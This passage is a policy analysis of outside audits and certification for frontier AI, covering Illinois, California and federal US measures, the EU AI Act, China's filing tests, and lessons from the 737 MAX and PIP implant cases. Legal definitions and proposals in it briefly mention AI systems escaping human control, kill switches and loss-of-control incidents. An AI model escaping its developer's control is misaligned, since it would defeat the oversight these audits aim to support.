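Sharing audits also saves agencies money. If ten agencies each demanded their own $1 million audit of the same developer, the total would be $10 million. If they shared one audit and each spent $50,000 checking its own planned use of the model, the total would be $1.5 million. FedRAMP's rules already work roughly this way. A mistake in the shared audit would affect all ten agencies, so they should use some of the $8.5 million in savings to have a second auditor repeat part of the work.

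Agencies should not make a level 2 audit a condition of bidding yet, because no auditor appears to have completed a full one and nobody has settled the criteria. They could start by requiring fingerprints, test records and a compliance audit of the developer's own safety framework, and give extra points for anything deeper. Once several qualified firms can do level 2 audits, governments could make them compulsory for the most dangerous uses. They could announce the deadline well in advance and bar suppliers that miss it from new deployments.

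## What do American laws, bills and pledges require of audits?

So far, only Illinois has a law that makes frontier developers hire an outside auditor, and that duty begins in 2028. California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to use them, and New York requires safety frameworks but no audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further than any state law. Six companies have signed a pledge at the White House that is not legally binding. Statutes are harder to undo than certificate requirements in government contracts, which officials can drop in a day, as the defence department did.

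| Instrument | Who needs an audit | What the auditor checks | Who may do it | Who sees the report | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | Any competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | The public and state officials, with redactions | Possible fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
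| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | The client, with no known duty to publish | The report must list remedies |
| New York RAISE Act (law) | Nobody | No outside audit | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (bill) | Developers with three-year revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Compliance with the developer's own framework | As in Illinois | The public, with redactions, and federal officials | Possible fine of up to $1 million a day |
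| FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment (bill) | Developers with three-year revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Whether catastrophic risk is acceptable | Verifiers with a federal licence | The public, with redactions, and federal officials in full | A written response within 14 days, and a possible emergency order if the danger is imminent |
| White House accord (pledge) | The six signatories | Whether the company's controls work as intended | An outside auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | The committee is to ensure that the company fixes the problem |

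### Illinois requires an audit, and New York does not

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company that meets these conditions later has 90 days to hire one. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

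The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, published the required report with each new model, and avoided misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must cover models that only the developer's staff use, which an ISO 42001 certificate can leave out. The audit does not cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section of the act.

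SB 315 does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. The developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 on a cyberattack test. The developer could raise the limit to 70 in March, then in April release a model that scored 65 without the extra safeguards. If it published the new version and its reasons on time, the auditor would have to report that it had complied.

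The law may not cover the hospital example. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. An attack on ten hospitals might fall outside the definition if a criminal directed the model step by step. The developer can still promise to test for such attacks. It is unclear, though, whether an Illinois auditor must check promises that go beyond catastrophic risk.

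Illinois does not license AI auditors. An auditor must show competence, follow generally accepted auditing standards, and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit Anthropic.

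The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Auditors normally have to document the evidence for their conclusions, so a complete ban on notes would be hard to reconcile with accepted auditing standards. The access rule also covers only "materials", so the two could dispute whether she may interview engineers or test a model.

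SB 315 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate. The list does not include the outside auditor. The omission is serious given OpenAI's dispute with employees it fired in October, two of whom believed they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators. Other whistleblower law might protect such conversations, but an engineer should be able to tell without consulting a lawyer.

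The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security also receive the redacted copy, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important passage.

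A developer that gets a bad report does not have to withdraw its model or follow the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it skips the audit. A level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so the first fine for skipping it might be no higher than the cost of the audit, and bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

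The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so the first auditor will have little to examine under this law. The law also sets no deadline for completing an audit, and the first public summary might not appear until 2029.

New York's amended RAISE Act (S.8828) uses the same basic template as the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) found that the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers are very similar apart from the Illinois audits. The audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York therefore requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but not to have an outsider check that they follow it. New York officials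 will be able to read the audit summaries published for Illinois, which should be useful if companies adopt the same framework in every state.

### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The laws apply to "covered AI audits", which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor might check whether the hospital developer has a reliable way to follow the safety framework that California already requires it to publish. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators narrowed this definition from an earlier version, which covered audits of whether an AI system or model met minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements.

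AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered audits in California (Mondaq, 2026). To register, an auditor lists the California laws it audits against, its services and any accreditations, and supplies a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. Registration seems closer to a business directory entry than to a professional licence, because the auditor describes its own qualifications.

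The rules on independence are stricter. Auditors cannot accept a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would be harder to defend under this rule than under the Illinois one. Auditors also cannot evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. An engineer who ran a developer's cyberattack tests until June 2029 could not audit those tests before June 2030.

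Each report must give the audit's scope, results, supporting documents and limitations, the steps needed to correct any deficiencies, and whether the client followed its own safety standards. The auditor must sign a compliance statement and keep the records for at least ten years. Licensed accountants are treated as already meeting some of these requirements. The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but these penalties don't apply to developers whose audits have bad results.

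California's SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from its clients' control. An IVO can charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must take account of misleading reports, poor records and weak cybersecurity, among other things. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance, but not on what it found at particular companies.

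California has set requirements for IVOs but not for the models they assess. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", but the enacted law contains neither. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs with the same state credential could judge the same model by different tests. The agency must also publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

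Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statute's deadline. Mondaq gives two different deadlines for opening the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Either date would give auditors at least a year before registration becomes compulsory.

The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to send the governor recommendations, developed with national experts, on four stronger measures: placing IVOs inside frontier developers, having them verify frameworks and risk assessments, creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models, and extending incident reporting to loss of control. The verification proposal comes closest to the Illinois audit and might go beyond it. But recommendations do not bind developers, and SB 813 expressly creates no duty to hire an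 IVO, so compulsory verification would probably need another law.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that HB 797 directs a state commission to investigate licensing for IVOs and recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition gave input on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California ones, so it is not a neutral observer.

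### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 originally offered developers a much larger reward for getting certified, because certification would have been an affirmative defence. Suppose criminals used a certified model to shut down a hospital's network, a patient died, and the family sued the developer. The developer could have escaped liability by showing that its model was certified at the time.

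Legislators replaced this with a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would have assumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the family proved otherwise. This would have helped the developer less, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway. The final law omits the presumption too. It makes an audit that followed a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury can consider the audit and still decide that it proves very little.

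This clause refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the developer passed. The family would therefore want to know what the auditor found. If she warned in March that the safeguards were weak, and the developer had done nothing by the July attack, the audit could help the family more than the company.

Mondaq tells developers that an audit can help reduce their liability, which is true if the auditor finds few problems or the company fixes them quickly. California's audits are voluntary, so a company that expects bad results may not commission one, or may keep its scope narrow. The law also leaves unclear which standards an audit must follow to count, which makes the audit's legal value harder to predict.

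Illinois's SB 315 does not let individuals sue over violations, but it leaves their existing legal rights intact. A family could still sue for negligence and try to use the published audit report as evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February, would instead protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. That would serve the public poorly, because a negligent developer could qualify without any outside check.

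### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of review

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Its sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and records no action since its referral there the same day. Because it is still a bill, it imposes no duties.

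The federal proposal would divide developers by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations would be a frontier developer and would have to publish a report with each new model. A "large" frontier developer would be one that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A "very large" one would have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test could considerably change which developers need audits. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI would need a federal audit but would be exempt in Illinois.

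Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. The rules on auditors' competence, payment and financial interests are almost identical to those in Illinois, but auditors would have an explicit right of access to staff and computer systems. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not make its audit easier by promising almost nothing. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million, enough to matter even to a large company.

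Very large developers would also need an adequacy assessment from a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including risk from models used only within the company. Risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each.

This is a real criterion, but it would be extremely hard to apply. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the worst plausible disaster would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and accept the risk, while one who puts it at 3% would calculate $30 billion and reject it. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. The criterion would also permit more danger from a more useful model, even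 if the people who benefit are not the people at risk.

The bill leaves much of this problem to the IVOs. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate, with advice from expert panels. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the risk, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This would give it a good reason to be strict, though Congress would still be relying on private firms to solve the problem.

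The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. If new information invalidated an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to file another report. This resembles the expiring certificates that Brundage and colleagues proposed. The developer would have 14 days to respond to a regular report, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate.

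The bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. It would fine a company for withholding access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting its response, but it lists no fine for rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary's regulations might require some corrective action. Otherwise, a developer could tell the IVO on day 14 that it planned to do nothing, receive a critical opinion a week later, and keep selling the model unless the danger was imminent.

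Licensed IVOs would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The exception covers deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would risk a billion-dollar judgment for an audit fee. But a careless IVO would face little beyond the loss of its licence, and victims could recover nothing from it. The bill gives developers no such immunity.

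### From a warning to an emergency order

If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes that decision, so it could investigate a suspicion for weeks first. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

An emergency order could suspend or restrict a model's development, sale or internal use. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the company if there was no time. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, so if the company waited until the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30, only five days would remain to issue a final order.

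A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. These are by far the strongest consequences in any of the instruments, but they depend on the Secretary because the IVO can only refer the matter, not stop the model.

The Secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Even the president would have to go through this process. This would give developers some protection from arbitrary orders, but the public would depend heavily on one political appointee's willingness to act.

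### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's framework law, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the Act's targets. Illinois would therefore lose its audit requirement. California's register might survive, since its duties fall on auditors, but a court would probably have to decide.

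A national rule would spare developers several overlapping audits, and the federal version is stronger than the Illinois one. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules. But states could no longer fill a gap if the federal rules proved too weak.

There could also be a period with no compulsory audits, because the preemption clause would take effect as soon as the bill became law. If that happened on 1 July 2027, Illinois could not enforce its audits in January 2028, and large developers would have until July 2028 to hire a federal auditor. The adequacy assessments would take longer to begin. If the first IVO received its licence in March 2028, very large developers would have until March 2029 to hire one. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state audit duties in force until the federal ones begin.

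If a future federal law leaves Illinois's own law in place, the state's emergency management agency can accept compliance with the federal rules instead, provided those rules include outside audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company pledged to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.

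The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for their work. The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If the hospital developer intended to run an easy cyberattack test, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had done so.

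The companies agreed on deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce the controls, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They promised only that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance.

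Hiring an auditor in four weeks is possible, especially for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already use outside evaluators. The accord's wording might allow them to count those arrangements. But the companies announced no date for an auditor's first report and no commitment to publish it. They will also choose their auditors at least four months before California's deadline for deciding who qualifies as an IVO.

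A company could still get into legal trouble by lying about its compliance. The FTC acted against TRUSTe for claiming to do annual checks that it often skipped, and a developer that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a similar case. A company that openly abandoned the accord would be much safer, because it would not be deceiving anyone.

The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due by the beginning of February 2027, when officials should know which companies have hired an auditor but may not yet have any audit findings.

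## Can a certificate count as regulatory approval?

No audit in the American laws, bills or pledges determines by itself whether a developer may release a model. Outside the United States, and in other industries, a certificate can determine, or nearly determine, whether a product may be released. How much it determines depends on which of three legal effects the law gives it.

The certificate may serve as evidence. A regulator deciding whether the hospital developer took proper precautions could weigh a clean audit along with everything else it knows, much as a jury can under California's new liability clause. The certificate may instead create a presumption that the developer has met the law, which a regulator that disagrees must overcome. Or the law may require a certificate before release, however safe the model is.

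The three effects differ most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for frontier AI. Suppose nobody can say whether a model would help an ordinary criminal. A regulator that treats the certificate as evidence can still find it unconvincing. If the certificate creates a presumption of compliance, the same doubt favours the developer. If the certificate is required for approval, the certifier may in practice have decided the matter before any official looks at the model.

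### How Europe's presumption works

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants or marks exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. It states many of these requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the details to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard against the act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission has its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, though they can still investigate and prove otherwise.

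A company gets this presumption by following the standard, whether or not it holds a certificate. A private certificate is only evidence that the company follows the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is not referenced in the Official Journal, so a certificate to that standard creates no presumption. The act makes an exception for some European cybersecurity certificates, which can themselves create a presumption that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements.

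Some products also need a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company) that a national government has designated to assess products under EU law. For most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including hiring and education, the developer instead assesses its own system, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on it. The developer of a face-recognition system can do the same only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, and otherwise needs a notified body. For AI in products such as medical devices, whether a notified body is needed depends on the existing rules for the product.

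The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, confirms that manufacturers can keep relying on harmonised standards instead of a notified body where the product rules allow it. Relying on standards does not take a product out of the high-risk category, according to the draft guidelines described in Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. But a standard can then replace an outside examination as well as guide one, so a weak standard would do more damage than if it served only as an examiner's checklist.

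An assistant that suggests diagnoses to hospital doctors would normally count as a medical device, and a notified body must assess most software of this kind. The notified body would examine the assistant in its intended use but would not approve the underlying model, which its developer may also sell to thousands of other customers.

### Late standards, later laws

The standards have taken much longer than legislators expected, and the European Union gave this as one reason for postponing its rules for high-risk AI. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, 12 months later than planned.

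To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft standard if national members supported it at the consultation stage. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation are held for the next version, so companies may get the legal benefit of following a standard with known, uncorrected faults.

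The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained its legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Following EN 18286 helps a company show that it meets the article on quality management, but creates no presumption that its system is accurate or secure.

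Standards for those questions are further behind. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went out for consultation in May 2026, and a standards catalogue lists January 2027 as the expected publication date for the cybersecurity standard. If the Commission again needs three months to add the reference, companies will have about eight months to apply the standard before December 2027.

According to the amending regulation's preamble, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. Bodies that want to continue after that period will need a full designation by the time it ends.

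### No approval for the model itself

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. A company doesn't need the EU's approval before selling one. If it trains a model with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American thresholds, the act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The company must then notify the Commission, but it can launch the model without waiting for an answer. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

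The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, so the penalties are far more serious than those in Illinois.

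Until a harmonised standard exists for these models, companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission has endorsed. The legal effect of following the code lies somewhere between evidence and a presumption of compliance, because the act reserves the full presumption for harmonised standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

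Under the code, qualified, independent outsiders should evaluate models with systemic risk, with two exceptions. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also qualify for it by making the work so unattractive that nobody suitable accepts it.

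An outside evaluation of the model is also much narrower than an audit of the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The code calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate". A developer could therefore comply with the code without hiring an auditor, and the public would depend on the Commission's staff to notice if the developer broke its commitments.

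### China's sample sizes and pass marks

China comes closest to requiring approval before the public can use a generative AI service. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's safety and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company submits its safety assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to a provincial office, which tests the service and passes the case to the national office. The government calls this a filing, but it works like a licence because the company must complete it before opening the service to the public. By the end of 2024, 302 services had been filed.

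The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that supports the filing process, took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to spreading false information, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and serious inaccuracy in services such as medical information. An appendix gives reference methods for checking a service, including minimum sample sizes.

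| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of each kind of data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, with software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
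| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

These criteria are unusually clear, so two assessors with the same questions and marking instructions should reach similar results. A sample of 1,000 is large enough, since a model whose true score was 88% would reach the 90% pass mark only about 3% of the time. The last two rows work well together, because a developer could pass the refusal test by making its model refuse everything, but that model would fail the other test. The other test includes questions about China's political system, history and beliefs, which a nervous developer might otherwise block entirely.

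The 90% mark applies to the model's direct answers, before any filter removes the worst of them, so it is less lenient than it looks. The larger weakness is that it is an average across all the questions. The question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, including 50 on each risk in the first two groups, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 on each of those risks. A model that answered every question on three of those risks unacceptably and everything else perfectly would score about 92.5% and pass this test.

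The developer also has a lot of control over the questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions in training to improve the model, and its instructions for building the assessment bank don't require different questions. Officials can guard against this by asking their own. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that they did, and that one company in Hangzhou failed its first attempt without learning clearly why. The process took that company months, so the published numbers evidently don't tell a developer everything it needs to know.

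The standard's 31 types of risk mainly concern the content of a model's answers. The list doesn't mention help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or an AI system escaping human control, although some of these dangers could fall under national security or illegal content. A model that wrote working attacks on hospital software might produce only a handful of bad answers in a sample of 1,000, and the pass mark would count them the same as any other bad answers. The standard calls for companies to reassess a model's safety after important updates, but they organise that assessment themselves.

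### Thirty days with the government

The United States has taken a much lighter approach to scrutiny before release. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

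This arrangement could help hospitals by letting defenders use a model early to find and repair flaws before criminals can use it to exploit them. The order mentions rural hospitals among the organisations that should get better defensive tools. But early access is not approval of the model. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence or clearance before release, and it attaches no legal benefit to taking part. A developer could cite the review in court as evidence of care, but couldn't claim that the government had certified the model as safe. The order would also give the NSA no power to stop the release of a model it found alarming, whereas emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could stop one.

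Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements to test models before release, and its work also covers biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

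Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes the order as significant, because it sets up a classified benchmark and a government-managed review period. A later administration or Congress could attach legal consequences to both. They would first have to address the benchmark's secrecy, because developers can't plan for a threshold they don't know, and the public can't judge whether it is sensible.

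### What the FAA didn't see in the 737 MAX

In US aviation, the regulator requires approval but delegates much of the checking. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design, but the FAA has long allowed manufacturers' own employees to do part of this work on its behalf. During the development of the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees working under this arrangement. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

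The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first told the FAA that the software would move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing, the company raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds. Some FAA staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what pilots should learn did not. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

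In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A congressional committee found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and didn't tell the agency.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more about systems that can move an aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must review critical design features, including the assumptions about how pilots will react, before it delegates that work, and it must approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act for it. Managers who interfere with those employees can face penalties. In 2019, the FAA had also taken back the job of issuing a safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it returned part of that job only in September 2025. These changes are sensible, but in 2024 an expert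 panel found that Boeing could still retaliate against employees who did the FAA's work, for example through their pay.

An AI developer could likewise expand what a model can do after the assessor examines it. Experts inside the company may know that the assessment is out of date, so a regulator needs a way to hear from them directly.

### The factory that knew when inspectors were coming

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, needed a notified body's certificate to sell its breast implants in Europe. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which examined the design documents and the quality system. The rules didn't generally require it to test the implants. From about 2001, PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents.

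TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and employees hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records, which could have revealed purchases of the industrial silicone, and never ordered an examination of the implants. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants had ruptured. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants.

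TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. But buyers need certificates most when a manufacturer is dishonest, and this one was of little use to them. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, though it had to investigate if evidence suggested a problem.

A new EU regulation the same year required surprise audits at least once every five years, with tests of samples, and tightened the supervision of notified bodies. Too few notified bodies qualified in time under the stricter rules, and manufacturers waited in long queues. In 2023 the EU postponed some deadlines to as late as the end of 2028 to avoid shortages of medical devices.

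An AI developer could commit a fraud like PIP's by showing the assessor one model and selling another. The assessor should therefore be able to check the live service unannounced and see records of computing use, which, like PIP's purchase records, are harder to falsify than a procedure manual.

### Should a regulator rely on the certificate?

The best argument for accepting certificates as approval is that governments lack the staff to do every assessment themselves. The FAA could not have quickly replaced 1,500 Boeing employees, and AI regulators must compete for engineers with companies that pay far more. Several private assessors can also work at once, while developers might have to queue for a single government office.

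Clear standards also help companies that want to obey the law. A small firm that sells hiring software will find it much easier to follow EN 18286 than to guess what a court would consider adequate quality management. With a presumption of conformity, the firm benefits from following the standard, and the authorities can concentrate on companies that ignored it or chose an unusual method.

These advantages depend on a regulator that can recognise a bad certificate. A government that delegates because it has no experts will have nobody to question the assessor's conclusion. Governments that delegate should therefore employ enough specialists to repeat a sample of the assessments, including some that the developer passed easily.

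Opponents worry that certificates based on weak criteria will protect companies from lawsuits by the people they harm. American medical law shows that this depends on the wording of the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient whose catheter burst during a heart procedure could not bring claims that its design was unsafe, because the device had federal approval. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court allowed a woman who had lost her arm to sue over a drug's warning label, although the same federal agency had approved the label. The device statute expressly limits state requirements, but the drug statute had no equivalent clause. While certification criteria remain as uncertain as they are now, an AI law should state that a certificate doesn't prevent lawsuits.

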